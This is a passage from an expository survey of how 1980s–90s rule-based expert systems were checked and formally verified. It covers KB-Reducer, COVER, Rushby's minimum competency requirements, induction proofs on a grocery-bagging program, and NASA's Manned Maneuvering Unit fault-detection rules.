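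Rushby wrote that the other rule checkers of the time would miss the contradiction too. This seems slightly unfair as a description of the ONCOCIN checker. Its table for D would contain a row in which A and B are both true, and it would flag the two rules that apply there. But it would flag the same row even if A and B could never be true together, because it does not check the rules that establish them. An expert would have to trace those rules by hand to find out whether A and B could both be true.

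Bellman and Walter proposed a method that follows the rules back to the inputs. Rushby restates it in simpler terms. For each value that the rules can conclude, combine all the conditions that lead to it. Then take each pair of incompatible values and ask whether both combined conditions can be true at once. In the example, the program concludes D if P or Q is true, and "not D" if Q or R is true. The rules contradict each other if some input satisfies

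(P or Q) and (Q or R).

Q alone satisfies the formula, as do P and R together. If no input satisfied it, the rules could never lead to both D and "not D".

A similar method finds gaps. Take all the conditions under which the rules give an attribute any value at all, join them with "or", and check whether the result is true for every input. Bellman and Walter's example has an attribute that should always be high, medium or false. Its value depends on a yes-or-no fact, A, and a whole number, n. If A is true, the rules say:

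- high if n is 35 or more;
- high if n is more than 10 and less than 35;
- false if n is 10 or less.

These cover every number. If A is false, they say:

- high if n is more than 20;
- medium if n is more than 6 and at most 20;
- false if n is less than 6.

No rule applies when A is false and n is exactly 6. A tester who tried n = 0, 5, 10, 20 and 25 would have found nothing wrong. Changing "less than 6" to "6 or less" closes the gap.

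Bellman and Walter needed several pages of algebra to find the gap. Rushby gave the combined formula to EHDM, a verification system developed at SRI, and used its theorem prover to try to show that the formula was always true. The prover failed. When Rushby changed the last condition to "6 or less", it succeeded in a couple of seconds. For formulas of this kind, which combine logic with simple arithmetic on whole numbers, the prover always reaches the right answer if it finishes, so its failure on the original formula meant that there was a gap.

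### KB-Reducer and the cost of checking

In 1987 Allen Ginsberg of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed KB-Reducer, a program that traces every conclusion in a rule base back to its inputs. It starts with the rules that depend only on inputs, moves on to the rules that depend on those, and continues until it has processed them all. The program lists the smallest sets of inputs that produce each conclusion.

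In Rushby's example, either P or Q alone is enough for A, and therefore for D. Either Q or R alone is enough for B, and therefore for "not D". Q appears on the lists for both D and "not D", so KB-Reducer reports a contradiction. It also reports that P and R together might cause one, unless the developer has declared that they can never occur together. The lists also help identify redundant rules, since a rule may be unnecessary if the other rules already supply every set of inputs it contributes.

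The analysis assumes that every rule fires as soon as its conditions are true and that no rule removes a fact. The toy cockpit adviser breaks both assumptions. Suppose its developer declares that the program must never advise both shutting down engine 1 and reducing its thrust. The inputs that trigger the thrust rule also satisfy the conditions of the shutdown rule, so KB-Reducer would report a contradiction. That report would be a false alarm if the program ran on OPS5, but correct if it ran on an inference engine that chooses which rule to fire at random.

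In the worst case, KB-Reducer has to check every set of inputs in which each input can be true, false or absent. There are 3ⁿ such sets for n inputs, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely happen, because the rules would have to distinguish between all of those sets, and no hand-written rule base was nearly large enough to do so. Preece and colleagues report that KB-Reducer took 10 hours of computing time to check a base of 570 rules, for which it generated 35,000 sets of inputs. Boeing later used a version of KB-Reducer on seven of its own systems. According to Preece, none of them reached the worst case, although the tool still needed a great deal of computing time.

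Other exact methods have the same difficulty. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any input satisfies a formula such as "(P or Q) and (Q or R)". Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Checking for gaps is equally hard, because a gap is an input that satisfies none of the rules' conditions. Programs that solve satisfiability problems have improved greatly since the 1980s and now handle many very large formulas from industry. If the rules use full first-order logic, with variables and functions, no method can decide every case.

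Preece and colleagues dealt with the cost by dividing the work. Their tool, COVER, which they developed at Concordia University in Montreal with funding from Bell Canada, offers three levels of checking:

| What COVER checks | Anomalies it can find | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| The connections between rules | Dead ends, missing values | In proportion to the number of rules |
| Every pair of rules | Duplicate, subsumed and directly conflicting rules | With the square of the number of rules |
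| Whole chains of rules | Deduced contradictions, redundant chains, missing rules | Exponentially in the worst case |

The quickest checks take minutes, so a developer can run them after adding a few rules. The slowest often take several hours and can be saved for major changes. Running the quick checks first also makes the results easier to understand. If two rules conflict directly, every pair of rule chains that ends with them conflicts too, so a single mistake can produce a long list of warnings.

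Searching for missing rules is the hardest part, so COVER limits the search in two ways. It considers only combinations of attributes that the existing rules connect. It also starts with small combinations, and once it finds one that no rule covers, it skips all the larger ones that contain it. For the base of 144 rules with 2.4 × 10²³ possible combinations, COVER examined about 11,000.

If no rule connects two attributes, COVER may never consider them together, and it may then miss a gap that exists because the expert never thought of the combination. Preece and colleagues defend restricting the check to connected attributes, arguing that treating every attribute as relevant to every other would overwhelm the expert with meaningless missing rules.

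### Contradictions in logic and in rule programs

It may seem that a standard test for logical consistency would do the work of these tools. Ginsberg gave a simple example of why it would not:

- If p, then q.
- If p and r, then not q.

Logicians call a set of statements consistent if some assignment of true and false makes them all true. The two rules are consistent in this sense, because both are true whenever p is false. Logically, they imply only that p and r are never true together, but a rule program does not infer this. If a user enters p and r, the program applies both rules and concludes both q and "not q".

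Suppose p means that a patient has an infection, q that the patient should receive penicillin, and r that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The rule base passes the logical test, yet it gives contradictory advice about every infected patient who is allergic to penicillin. A reader would probably treat the allergy rule as an exception to the general one. Some inference engines do the same by trying the more specific rule first and using the general rule only as a fallback. The two rules may be correct as written for such an engine.

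Negative facts cause a similar difficulty. Many rule programs make a closed-world assumption, treating any statement they cannot deduce as false. Rushby's example is a program that assumes alligators are not vegetarians because it cannot deduce that they are. Ordinary logic makes no such assumption, so a checker that treats the rules as logical statements may derive different conclusions from them than the program does.

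Rushby complained that none of the completeness and consistency tests he reviewed came with a formal definition of "complete" or "consistent". He blamed the rule languages, which had no clear semantics, and thought researchers would have to provide one before they could design good algorithms. Preece and colleagues later used logic to define redundancy, conflict, circularity and gaps. By their definition, a rule base contains a conflict if some possible input leads to a forbidden set of conclusions, so the penicillin rules do conflict. But their definitions apply only to rule bases in which conclusions are never withdrawn. In 1999, *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* still listed the lack of a suitable semantics for expert-system languages among the main gaps in the field.

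### Whether the tools found the errors that matter

The tools found mistakes in working systems. Preece reports that KB-Reducer detected a variety of faults at Boeing, and that COVER found faults in systems developed by Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services. Not every anomaly was a fault, and somebody usually had to investigate each one. Preece's main explanation is that few real systems consist purely of logical statements. Most depend to some extent on the order in which things happen, which these tools ignore.

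Rushby accepted in 1988 that rule checkers found a significant number of problems. The people who built the tools took this as evidence that the tools worked, but Rushby suggested it might equally be evidence that rule bases are a dangerously unstructured way to store knowledge. He reasoned that if such crude tools could find mistakes, many deeper ones probably remained. He concluded that the checkers dealt with "only the symptoms, rather than the causes" of unreliability.

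He supported this with a comparison by Pearce of two expert systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical power system. Developers wrote the rules of one by hand. For the other, a program generated the rules from a qualitative model of the power system, a simplified description of how its parts behave. Pearce analysed both with KIC, a rule checker similar to CHECK, and tested them on 14 simulated failures:

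| | Hand-written rules | Rules generated from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems that KIC found | 7 | 0 |
| Failures diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The generated system also took half as long to develop. Rushby compared its rules to the machine code that a compiler produces. Programmers usually look for mistakes in the source code instead, because it is easier to read. In the same way, engineers could check the model of the power system and regenerate the rules whenever they changed it.

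Fourteen simulated failures on one satellite are not much evidence, and Rushby does not say whether any of the seven problems caused any of the four wrong diagnoses. Generated rules also inherit any gap in the model, such as a missing way for a battery to fail, and a rule checker may not detect it. Electrical engineers understand power systems well enough to model them, but nobody had a comparable model from which to generate ONCOCIN's rules about how much chemotherapy a particular patient could tolerate.

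COVER's results give Rushby's argument some support. Preece reports that COVER's simplest checks, which look for dead ends and missing values, found the highest percentage of faults. A stricter language would prevent many of these faults. If rule languages made programmers declare the legal values of every attribute, as many ordinary programming languages do, the computer would reject "PROFESOR" before the program ran. Rushby recommended developing such languages.

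Preece and Shinghal, who built later tools, also describe anomalies as symptoms of probable errors in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*. Anomalies can still be worth fixing. Declaring legal values would not have prevented the conflict between rules 69 and 600, which used legal values but disagreed about how much of a toxic drug to give a patient with poor blood counts. The checker found that conflict without any test cases.

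Rushby's worry about deeper errors is harder to answer, because consistency and completeness are weak requirements. If somebody doubled every dose in ONCOCIN's rules, the rules would be as consistent as before, and the checker would produce the same table and warnings. To detect the change, the checker would need an independent statement about doses, such as a maximum that the program must never exceed. Rushby thought developers might be able to prove minimum competency requirements of this kind.

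## Proving that a rule program cannot do a forbidden thing

A maximum dose is much easier to write down than the right dose for every patient, and Rushby built a scheme for specifying AI software around this difference. He separated service requirements, such as input and output formats, speed and the explanations the program must offer, from competency requirements, which concern knowledge or human skill. Developers can state service requirements as exactly as they would for any other software. Rushby divided competency requirements into desired competency, which is how well the program should perform, and minimum competency, which is how badly it may perform.

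Developers often have to measure desired competency against people. In one evaluation of MYCIN, a panel of experts judged its recommendations without knowing which came from a computer, and rated 65% of them correct. None of the nine people in the comparison, who ranged from students to faculty members, scored above 62.5%. But the score does not measure how bad MYCIN's other recommendations were, and they could have been anything from slightly odd to fatal. A minimum competency requirement limits how bad they can be. Rushby thought that formal guarantees of minimum competency might do more than evidence of skill to get AI software accepted for serious work.

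### Checking each plan or proving the planner

SRI's expert system AALPS, the Automated Air Load Planning System, planned how to load army divisions, with their tanks and helicopters, onto transport aircraft. The best loading plan is hard to define, and checking whether a given plan is the best is harder still. But AALPS had a precise minimum competency requirement that the aircraft's trim, or balance in flight, stay within certain limits at every stage of unloading. The crew might have to drop some of the cargo by parachute. Moving heavy equipment inside the aircraft and then dropping it would shift the centre of gravity, and too large a shift would make the aircraft unstable.

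One way to enforce this is to write a second program that takes each finished plan, computes the centre of gravity at every stage, and rejects the plan if the aircraft would ever go out of trim. Another is to prove that AALPS can never produce such a plan. Rushby wrote that a proof, if feasible, would guarantee the safety of every plan, though he did not attempt one for AALPS.

Checking each output, which some people now propose for general AI systems, is usually easier than proving the planner safe. The checker only has to do some mechanics calculations, however complicated the planner is, and it still works when the planner's rules change, whereas a proof would need repair. But when the checker rejects a plan, the user is left without one. An army loading aircraft on the ground can ask for another plan, but a pilot who needs advice about a failing engine may not have time. Neither method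 helps if the data are wrong. If a tank weighs more than the records show, the checker may accept a dangerous plan, and a proof about the planner would rely on the same false weight.

For some tasks, nobody can write a test that recognises an acceptable answer. Rushby's example is a program that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile. Everything people know about telling them apart is already in the rules, so there is no independent specification to check the rules against. People can still write a partial specification. Rushby suggested that the program must classify any aircraft that has locked its fire-control radar on you as hostile, whatever the other evidence. He mentions a claim that British ships' radar failed to treat incoming Exocet missiles as hostile during the Falklands War because the missiles' radar signature belonged to France, a NATO ally.

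This requirement protects against only one kind of mistake. A program that classifies every aircraft as hostile satisfies it but would shoot down its own side. Preventing that takes another requirement, and people may find it harder to agree on what shows that an aircraft is certainly friendly.

Rushby also proposed safety requirements on a program's internal state. For example, a program should never classify a radar track as both a ship and a plane, even for a moment. This requirement is an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state the program can reach.

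### Induction over rule firings

The state of a rule program is the contents of its working memory, and each time a rule fires, the program moves to a new state. To prove an invariant by induction, somebody has to show two things:

- The statement is true before any rule fires.
- For every rule, if the statement is true and the rule's conditions hold, the statement is still true after the rule fires.

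Let I be the invariant and s₀ the starting state. The proof must show that I(s₀) is true. It must also show, for each rule with condition C, that whenever I(s) and C(s) are true, I(s′) is true, where s′ is the state after the rule fires in s.

If both parts succeed, the statement is true before any rule fires and stays true after every firing, whichever applicable rule the inference engine chooses. The work grows with the number of rules rather than the number of states. A program with 100 rules needs 100 short arguments for each invariant, even if it has far too many states to examine.

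### The grocery-bagging program

Rushby demonstrated the method on a toy expert system from a textbook by Patrick Winston, which packs groceries into bags. He took three of its rules:

- Large-item rule: in the large-item stage, if a large item is waiting and some bag is empty or holds large items, and that bag is not full, put the item in it.
- Medium-item rule: in the medium-item stage, do the same with medium items.
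- Small-item rule: in the small-item stage, if a small item is waiting and any bag is not full, put the item in that bag.

Winston did not define "full", so Rushby defined a bag as full when it contains 6 large items, 12 medium items or 24 small items. A large item therefore takes up as much room as two medium items or four small ones, and a bag can hold any mixture with the same total size as 24 small items.

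The safety property is that no bag ever holds 30 lb or more, because it might break at that weight. Nobody knows the weight of each product, but large items weigh at most 4 lb, and medium and small items at most 2 lb.

Winston's shop sells six products, including bread, ice cream and a small jar of something called glop. Rushby counted 6ʳ possible orders of r items. For orders of up to 100 items, the total is

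6⁰ + 6¹ + … + 6¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.8 × 10⁷⁷.

No computer could run that many tests. The figure may overstate the number needed, because it counts the same groceries in a different sequence as a different order. If only the quantity of each product matters, there are about 1.7 billion orders, and a computer that ran a thousand tests a second would finish in about 20 days. But the sequence can affect what a rule program does, since many inference engines give priority to rules that match the newest facts. The tests would also cover only the six products on sale, while a proof covers any product within the weight limits.

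The proof begins with empty bags, which weigh nothing. Next, suppose that every bag currently weighs less than 30 lb, and consider what each rule could do:

| Rule | Heaviest bag it might add to | Heaviest item it might add | Heaviest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-item | 5 × 4 = 20 lb | 4 lb | 24 lb |
| Medium-item | 11 × 2 = 22 lb | 2 lb | 24 lb |
| Small-item | 14 × 2 = 28 lb | 2 lb | 30 lb |

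The large-item rule adds only to a bag that is not full, so there are at most five large items in the bag already. The same reasoning limits the medium-item rule to bags with at most 11 medium items. But a bag with 14 small items is far from full, and if each weighs 2 lb, the next one brings the bag to 30 lb. The proof fails at the small-item rule. (With lighter items a bag could start even closer to 30 lb, but one failure is enough.)

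Rushby concluded from this that the program was unsafe. He was right, but a failed induction step does not prove that a program is unsafe. The step covers every state in which the invariant holds, including states the program can never reach, so it was still possible that no bag would ever contain 28 lb of small items. Showing that the fault is real requires finding a run that leads to it.

Fifteen 2 lb jars of glop are enough. No large or medium items are waiting, so the program starts filling an empty bag with jars. The bag weighs 28 lb after the 14th jar and 30 lb after the 15th. The program would not classify the bag as full until the 24th jar, when it would weigh 48 lb.

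This happens because "full" refers to the size of the items, not their weight. A bag full of large or medium items weighs at most 24 lb, but a small item can weigh as much as a medium one and take up half as much space.

### Repairing the rule

Rushby suggested buying stronger sacks or adding a constraint to the small-item rule, but did not say which constraint. An obvious choice is to allow no more than 14 small items in a bag. This would not fix the fault, although the program would then handle the 15 jars of glop correctly and a tester who reran that order might well declare it fixed. A bag with four large items weighs up to 16 lb and still has room for eight small ones, and the seventh can bring it to 30 lb.

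It is safer to work backwards from what the rule must achieve. After the rule fires, the bag must weigh less than 30 lb. The new item may weigh 2 lb, so before the rule fires the bag must weigh less than 28 lb. The program doesn't know the exact weight of any bag, but it can calculate the greatest possible weight from the number of large, medium and small items in it:

W = 4L + 2M + 2S.

W is always an even number, so the repaired rule needs the extra condition that W is at most 26 lb. The bag then weighs at most 28 lb after the rule fires. The arguments for the other two rules and for empty bags stay the same. All the steps now succeed, so no bag can reach 30 lb.

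This proof depends on the interpretation of the large-item rule. The rule refers to a bag "with large items", which Rushby took to mean a bag containing only large items. If the rule also applies to mixed bags, the program is unsafe again. A bag with one large item and 12 small ones might weigh 28 lb and have room for another large item, which would bring it to 32 lb.

In practice the program probably never does this, because it packs all the large items before it starts on the small ones. But using that fact in the proof requires proving it, which takes a second invariant that bags contain only large items during the large-item stage. Proofs by induction often need extra invariants like this, because the safety property alone does not contain enough information about how the program reaches its present state.

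The second invariant also depends on the rules that move the program from one stage to the next, which Rushby left out. He explicitly assumed that his three rules covered every relevant change of state. If someone later added a rule that returned the program to the large-item stage when a customer brought another bottle of Pepsi, the second invariant would be false, and a bag might break even though the three rules in the proof had not changed.

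### Giving the proof to a computer

Checking every rule by hand is tedious and error-prone. In *Proving properties of rule-based systems* (1991), Waldinger and Stickel at SRI turned questions about rule programs into conjectures for a theorem prover called SNARK.

They encoded each program as a set of axioms, which they called its system theory. The axioms describe the rules, how the rule language works, and relevant facts about the subject. For the bagging program, one axiom might be that no small item weighs more than 2 lb. Another might be that when the small-item rule puts an item in a bag, the bag's weight in the next state is its present weight plus the item's weight. The conjecture to prove would be that every bag weighs less than 30 lb in every state the program can reach. If the prover derives the conjecture from the axioms, the program has the property, provided the axioms describe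 the program correctly.

SNARK could reason by mathematical induction as well as in first-order logic. Induction is essential because there is no fixed limit on how many times the rules may fire. Without it, a prover could follow the program through a thousand firings but could not draw a conclusion about runs of every length.

Waldinger and Stickel used the same approach to look for anomalies and to try to prove that a program always stops. A common way to prove this is to find a number that falls each time a rule fires and cannot go below zero, such as the number of groceries still waiting to be bagged. They also generated test cases by proving conjectures. A proof that some order overloads a bag can work by producing such an order, like the 15 jars of glop.

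Unlike KB-Reducer, the method using SNARK allowed rules that delete facts from working memory, as the bagging program does each time it takes an item off its list of groceries waiting to be bagged. However, users had to write axioms for the rule language as well as for the rules. SNARK did the deduction, but people still had to decide what to prove and describe the program accurately.

Waldinger and Stickel reported proving properties of "a number of simple rule-based systems". They also found that attempting proofs was a good way to write a specification for a program that lacked one. In a longer article, *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems* (1992), they recommended building up the specification gradually by trying to prove a series of conjectures. The bagging example shows why this can work. Until the proof failed, nothing in the program suggested that "full" should have anything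 to do with weight.

They added that developers could use the finished specification to rebuild the system as conventional software. Rushby had reached a similar conclusion in 1988, when he wrote that software with the strictest requirements should probably show the least "AI-like" behaviour. On this view, an expert system helps people find out what a program should do, and they may not need it afterwards. This approach, like generating rules from a model, suits loading aircraft better than medicine.

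SNARK remained in use after interest in expert systems faded. According to *A Guide to SNARK* (Stickel, Waldinger and Chaudhri, 2000), it became the deductive core of NASA's Amphion, a system that assembled programs from existing software components.

### Proving that the work gets done

The repaired bagging program has another fault. If there is only one bag and the customer buys 15 jars of glop, the program packs 14 and never packs the last one. The safety property still holds because no bag breaks, so a proof of the weight limit could not reveal this fault. To rule it out, the specification also needs the liveness property that every item eventually goes into a bag.

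Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found a suitable logic in work on concurrent programs. These programs run several processes at once, and any of them may take the next step. This creates a difficulty similar to that in a rule program, where any of several rules may fire. Cunningham (1989), in *The Shared Dataspace Approach to Concurrent Computation*, developed a model and notation called Swarm, in which the parts of a concurrent program communicate through a shared store of data and find data by its content, much as a production rule finds matching facts in working memory. Cunningham and Roman (1989), in *Toward Formal Verification of Rule-Based Systems*, pointed out this resemblance and used a logic for Swarm to reason about a simple program.

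In *Applying Formal Verification Methods to Pure Rule-Based Programs*, Gamble, Roman and colleagues (1991) represented a rule program in Swarm and wrote its specification as assertions about the Swarm version. They then proved the assertions in a logic modelled on UNITY, a system for concurrent programs. They described Swarm as the first rule-based model with an axiomatic proof logic.

UNITY has separate statements for safety and progress. One safety statement is "p unless q", which means that once p is true, it stays true at least until q becomes true. The main progress statement is "p leads to q", which means that whenever p is true, q is true then or at some later time. To prove a progress statement, one finds an action that will make q true and checks that nothing can make p false in the meantime without making q true. Longer proofs chain several such steps.

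To satisfy the liveness property, the bagging program needs one more rule, which opens a new bag when a small item is waiting and no bag can take it. Suppose that n small items are waiting, that nobody adds any more, and that the shop does not run out of bags. If some bag can take an item, the small-item rule can pack one, which leaves n − 1. If no bag can take one, the new rule opens a bag that can. So whenever n items are waiting, there will later be fewer than n. The number cannot fall below zero, so eventually none are left. The new rule adds only one line to the safety proof, because an empty bag weighs nothing.

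This argument assumes fairness, which means that a rule that stays ready to fire will eventually fire. Suppose the program also had a rule that kept updating a clock on the till. An inference engine that always gave priority to the newest facts, as OPS5 does, might keep updating the clock forever and leave the groceries on the counter. This would invalidate the liveness proof but not the safety proof.

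Roman, Gamble and Ball (1991), in *Formal Verification of Pure Production Systems Programs*, avoided this difficulty by limiting their method to programs without conflict resolution, which they called "pure". They illustrated it on one simple rule-based program. The method does not cover the toy cockpit adviser as it stands, because the adviser's safety depends on OPS5's order of preference.

Developers can often avoid the restriction by writing the order of events into the rules themselves. In the bagging program, the large-item rule fires only when working memory contains a fact that identifies the current stage, so the program does not rely on the inference engine to ensure that large items are packed first. The cockpit adviser would only need a condition in its shutdown rule that engine 2 is working. A proof would then no longer depend on how the inference engine chooses between rules,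 and a person reading the rule could see why it was safe.

### From toy programs to larger ones

Preece reviewed these proofs in the 1990s, along with work at Honeywell that applied Dijkstra's methods to rule programs. Dijkstra's best-known method calculates what must be true before an action to guarantee a given result afterwards. The repaired small-item rule got its limit of 26 lb this way. Preece wrote that this work had dealt only with small "toy" systems, except at IBM, where developers had succeeded on an industrial scale by adapting Cleanroom. In Cleanroom, teams review arguments for the correctness of each part of a program as they write it.

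For the other methods, finding the invariants and obtaining an exact description of the program were harder than carrying out the proof steps. Even 100 rules and ten invariants require only 1,000 steps, most of them easy, so the number of steps does not explain why these methods stayed small. Rushby compared the rule languages of 1988 to conventional programming languages of the 1960s, whose designers cared more about power and convenience than about precise meaning. Anyone who wanted to use Swarm or SNARK therefore had to translate the program first, and any mistake in the translation would produce a valid proof about a different program.

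Later tools automated more of the routine work. Companies now use rule programs to automate business decisions. *Using Constraints to Verify Properties of Rule Programs*, by Berstel and Leconte, describes how to check these programs with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. For the original small-item rule, the solver could search for a bag that weighs less than 30 lb and is not full, and an item of at most 2 lb, that together weigh 30 lb or more. It might return a 28 lb bag and a 2 lb jar. With the extra condition in the rule, there would be no solution.

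*Formal specification and verification of rule-based artificial intelligence systems using Event-B*, a recent preprint, expresses rules in Event-B, a specification language that uses set theory and first-order logic. The Rodin tool generates the induction steps and tries to prove them automatically. The method also covers livelock, in which rules keep firing without making progress. In a case study of SmartAir, a program that controls a fan, the method found conflicting rules and removed redundant ones. The case study is a useful demonstration of automation, but success with a fan controller does not show whether people could find the invariants for a large medical or military rule base.

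Rushby had meanwhile looked for a more realistic test than the grocery example. In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) tried his proposals on NASA's rules for the Manned Maneuvering Unit, which Lockheed also checked with DEVA. The rules were a prototype that nobody had tested exhaustively, so they might still contain faults.

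## A NASA expert system for a faulty space backpack

An astronaut wearing the Manned Maneuvering Unit steered with two hand controllers, one for moving in a straight line and one for rotating. Electronics turned each command into signals to valves, which released nitrogen gas through some of the backpack's 24 thrusters. The backpack had two complete sets of electronics and thrusters, called side A and side B. In primary mode, both sides worked together. If one side failed, the astronaut could switch to backup mode and use the other side alone. If that side failed too, the shuttle would have to retrieve the astronaut.

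Astronauts had to find and isolate faults by hand, which limited how NASA could use the backpack. In 1988 Dennis Lawler and Linda Williams of the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas reported on a prototype expert system to automate this. It used a much simplified model of the backpack, but they described it as a serious attempt to apply current AI to a task that would ultimately be critical. They gave Rushby and Crow the source code, knowing that the evaluation might be unfavourable.

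The program detected faults by comparing what the electronics did with a table of what they should do. For example, when the astronaut commands a positive pitch rotation in primary mode, side A should fire thrusters B1 and F3, and side B should fire none. If the signals to the valves differ from the table, the program suspects the side responsible. It then tests both sides in backup mode, beginning with the suspect, and acts on the results:

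- If both sides work in backup mode, use the one that did not fail in primary mode.
- If only one side works, use that one.
- If neither works, call for help.

Lawler and Williams wrote the program in CLIPS. Of its 104 rules, 73 encoded the thruster tables, 14 handled recovery from an electronics failure, 7 tested the gas tanks and thrusters, and 10 printed messages or ran demonstrations. Rushby and Crow's formal work left out the tank rules, which were too rudimentary to be worth specifying.

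### What the program had to do

Rushby and Crow began with four minimum competency requirements that would suit any system of this kind:

- Faults in a certain class do not go undetected.
- The system does not detect faults that do not exist.
- Recovery leaves the equipment working, or at least safe.
- The process of finding and correcting faults never puts the equipment in an unsafe state.

They classed detection and recovery as liveness properties, and the avoidance of false alarms and unsafe states as safety properties.

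The program's model of the backpack left out a great deal, so they had to decide which faults it should be responsible for. They required it to detect any real fault that its model could represent, and thought the design met this requirement. They were less confident about false alarms. The model allowed only one command at a time, whereas the real electronics could handle a rotation and a straight-line movement together. The real backpack could also hold its orientation automatically, by firing thrusters for about a hundredth of a second, three times a second. A program that checked the valves between pulses might find every thruster off and report a fault. (In the real backpack, the gyros were inside the electronics, so the program could not have monitored their signals in the way its model assumed.)

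A working system would also have to monitor the valves continuously. Its designers would need to decide how often to take readings and whether a single wrong reading was enough to judge one side of the backpack faulty. The prototype processed only one set of readings at a time, so it could not be used to investigate these questions.

The requirement about unsafe states raised doubts about the recovery procedure. The program assumed that a side could fail in primary mode and still work in backup mode. Based on the backpack's documentation, Rushby and Crow thought that a side that failed in one mode would almost certainly fail in the other. Testing the suspect side first could therefore fire the wrong thrusters and put the astronaut at risk. They thought it would be safer to switch to the other side immediately and retry the suspect side only if the other also failed. They still used the program's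 procedure as the specification for their proof, so even a successful proof would have shown only that the rules followed a questionable procedure.

For fault detection, they used an idea from Rushby and Whitehurst (1989). *Formal verification of AI software* had identified two ways to specify expert systems. Constraint satisfaction suits a program like AALPS, whose loading plans must stay within stated limits. Model inversion suits diagnosis. A model of a device normally predicts effects from causes, and diagnosis inverts the model by working back from the observed effects to the causes that could explain them.

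For the backpack, the model of each side is a function with six inputs:

(movement command, rotation command, gyro command, electronics mode, attitude-hold mode, gyro mode) → thrusters that should fire.

The model also includes the hypothesis that this side is working normally in its current mode. If it is, the observed thruster signals should equal the function's output. If they differ, the hypothesis is false, and the program should declare that side faulty in that mode. NASA's data book listed the function's values in tables, so writing this specification didn't require an expert's judgement.

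### A mathematical description of CLIPS

To prove that the rules met the specification, Rushby and Crow also needed an exact account of what a CLIPS program does. They simplified the language by leaving out input, output and the creation of new rules while a program runs. Their definitions drew on work by Waldinger and Stickel.

Working memory is a set of facts, W. Each rule, k, has four sets of its own:

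- Pₖ, the facts that must be in working memory for the rule to apply;
- Nₖ, the facts that must be absent;
- Rₖ, the facts that the rule removes;
- Aₖ, the facts that it adds.

A rule may contain variables. For example, a condition might be "side x is on", where x can be A or B. A substitution, θ, replaces each variable with a particular value, and Pₖθ means the set Pₖ after the replacement. The rule is applicable if all the required facts are in working memory and none of the forbidden ones are:

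applicable(k, θ, W) means Pₖθ ⊆ W and Nₖθ ∩ W = ∅.

When the rule fires, it removes one set of facts and adds another:

apply(k, θ, W) = (W − Rₖθ) ∪ Aₖθ.

Here is a slightly simplified rule from the backpack program. It requires four facts: "electronics fault", "side B suspect", "side A on" and "side B on". It removes "electronics fault" and "side A on", and adds "side A off". If working memory contains just the four required facts, then after the rule fires it contains

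{side B suspect, side B on, side A off}.

The backpack is now running on side B alone, ready for a test of side B in backup mode.

The next definition covers conflict resolution. The function select(W) returns an applicable rule together with a substitution, or "halt" if no rule is applicable. The whole recognize-act cycle is then a function that calls itself:

- If select(W) = halt, then RAC(W) = W.
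- Otherwise, RAC(W) = RAC(apply(select(W), W)).

The program picks a rule, applies it, and repeats this with the updated working memory. When no rules are left to apply, the contents of working memory are the result.

Defining exactly which rule select returns is much harder. Like OPS5, the version of CLIPS that Rushby and Crow studied did not immediately repeat a rule on unchanged facts, and it generally preferred rules triggered by newer facts. A programmer could also give a rule a number called its salience, and rules with higher salience generally took priority. The choice therefore depended on the history of the run as well as the facts in working memory, so select needed that history as a second input. Rushby and Crow thought a full definition would amount to modelling the core of the inference engine.

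They avoided this by using approximate semantics, which Rushby and Whitehurst had introduced. An approximate semantics leaves out some details of how a language works but keeps enough to prove useful properties. Here they assumed only that select returns an applicable rule.

### Weak verification

A proof based on this semantics holds no matter which applicable rule the inference engine selects. Rushby and Crow called this "weak verification" and gave conditions for proving three kinds of property.

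For an invariant, the condition is the induction over rule firings that Rushby had applied to the grocery-bagging program. But an invariant describes one state at a time, so it cannot directly express an instruction such as "switch off side A, then test side B". For this they used a transition property, T, which relates the states before and after a rule fires. The condition is that every applicable rule satisfies it:

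- If applicable(k, θ, W) is true, then T(W, apply(k, θ, W)) is true.

For example, a transition property could allow the program to move from testing side B to declaring it good or bad, but not to go straight from the test to calling for help. Before they worked on the backpack, Rushby and Crow had not considered requirements about the order of steps.

The condition for proving that a program stops is a more general version of counting the groceries still waiting to be bagged. It uses any way of comparing working memories, written ≫, that allows no endless descending sequence:

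W ≫ apply(select(W), W).

To prove that a program terminates, one must show that each rule firing makes working memory "smaller". A weak proof must show this for every applicable rule, because it leaves unspecified how select chooses which one to fire. No such comparison exists for the complete backpack program, because it loops forever when the astronaut gives no command.

Weak verification cannot prove anything that depends on the inference engine's choice. It could not prove the toy cockpit adviser safe, because the adviser is safe under OPS5's order of preference but not under random choice. For the same reason, it usually cannot prove exactly what answer a program will give.

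### Testing whether the order of rules matters

If a program reaches the same final result whichever applicable rule it fires first, its developers can safely ignore conflict resolution. Mathematicians call this property confluence, or the Church–Rosser property, and have studied it in term rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing one expression with another, such as x + 0 with x. Rushby and Crow investigated whether the Knuth–Bendix method, a standard test for confluence, would work on programs like those written in CLIPS.

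The method looks for pairs of rules whose conditions overlap. For each pair, it takes the simplest case where both rules apply, applies each rule separately, and checks whether the two results can lead to the same final result. If they can for every pair, and the system always stops, the system is confluent.

Consider these four rules:

- Replace A with B.
- Replace A with C.
- Replace B with D.
- If E is absent, replace C with D.

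The only overlap is between the two rules that replace A. Starting from A alone, the program can go through B or C, but it reaches D either way. The Knuth–Bendix method finds nothing wrong. Now suppose working memory contains both A and E:

| Starting facts | If the program replaces A with B | If the program replaces A with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, then D | C, then D |
| A and E | B and E, then D and E | C and E, then stops |

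With E present, the program can change B into D but cannot change C, so it has two possible final results.

The method misses this because it examines only the simplest case in which two rules overlap. That is enough in ordinary term rewriting, where adding something elsewhere in an expression never stops a rule from applying. But in a rule program, an extra fact can block any rule that requires that fact to be absent. Neither of the rules that replace A mentions E, so examining those two rules would give no reason to consider E.

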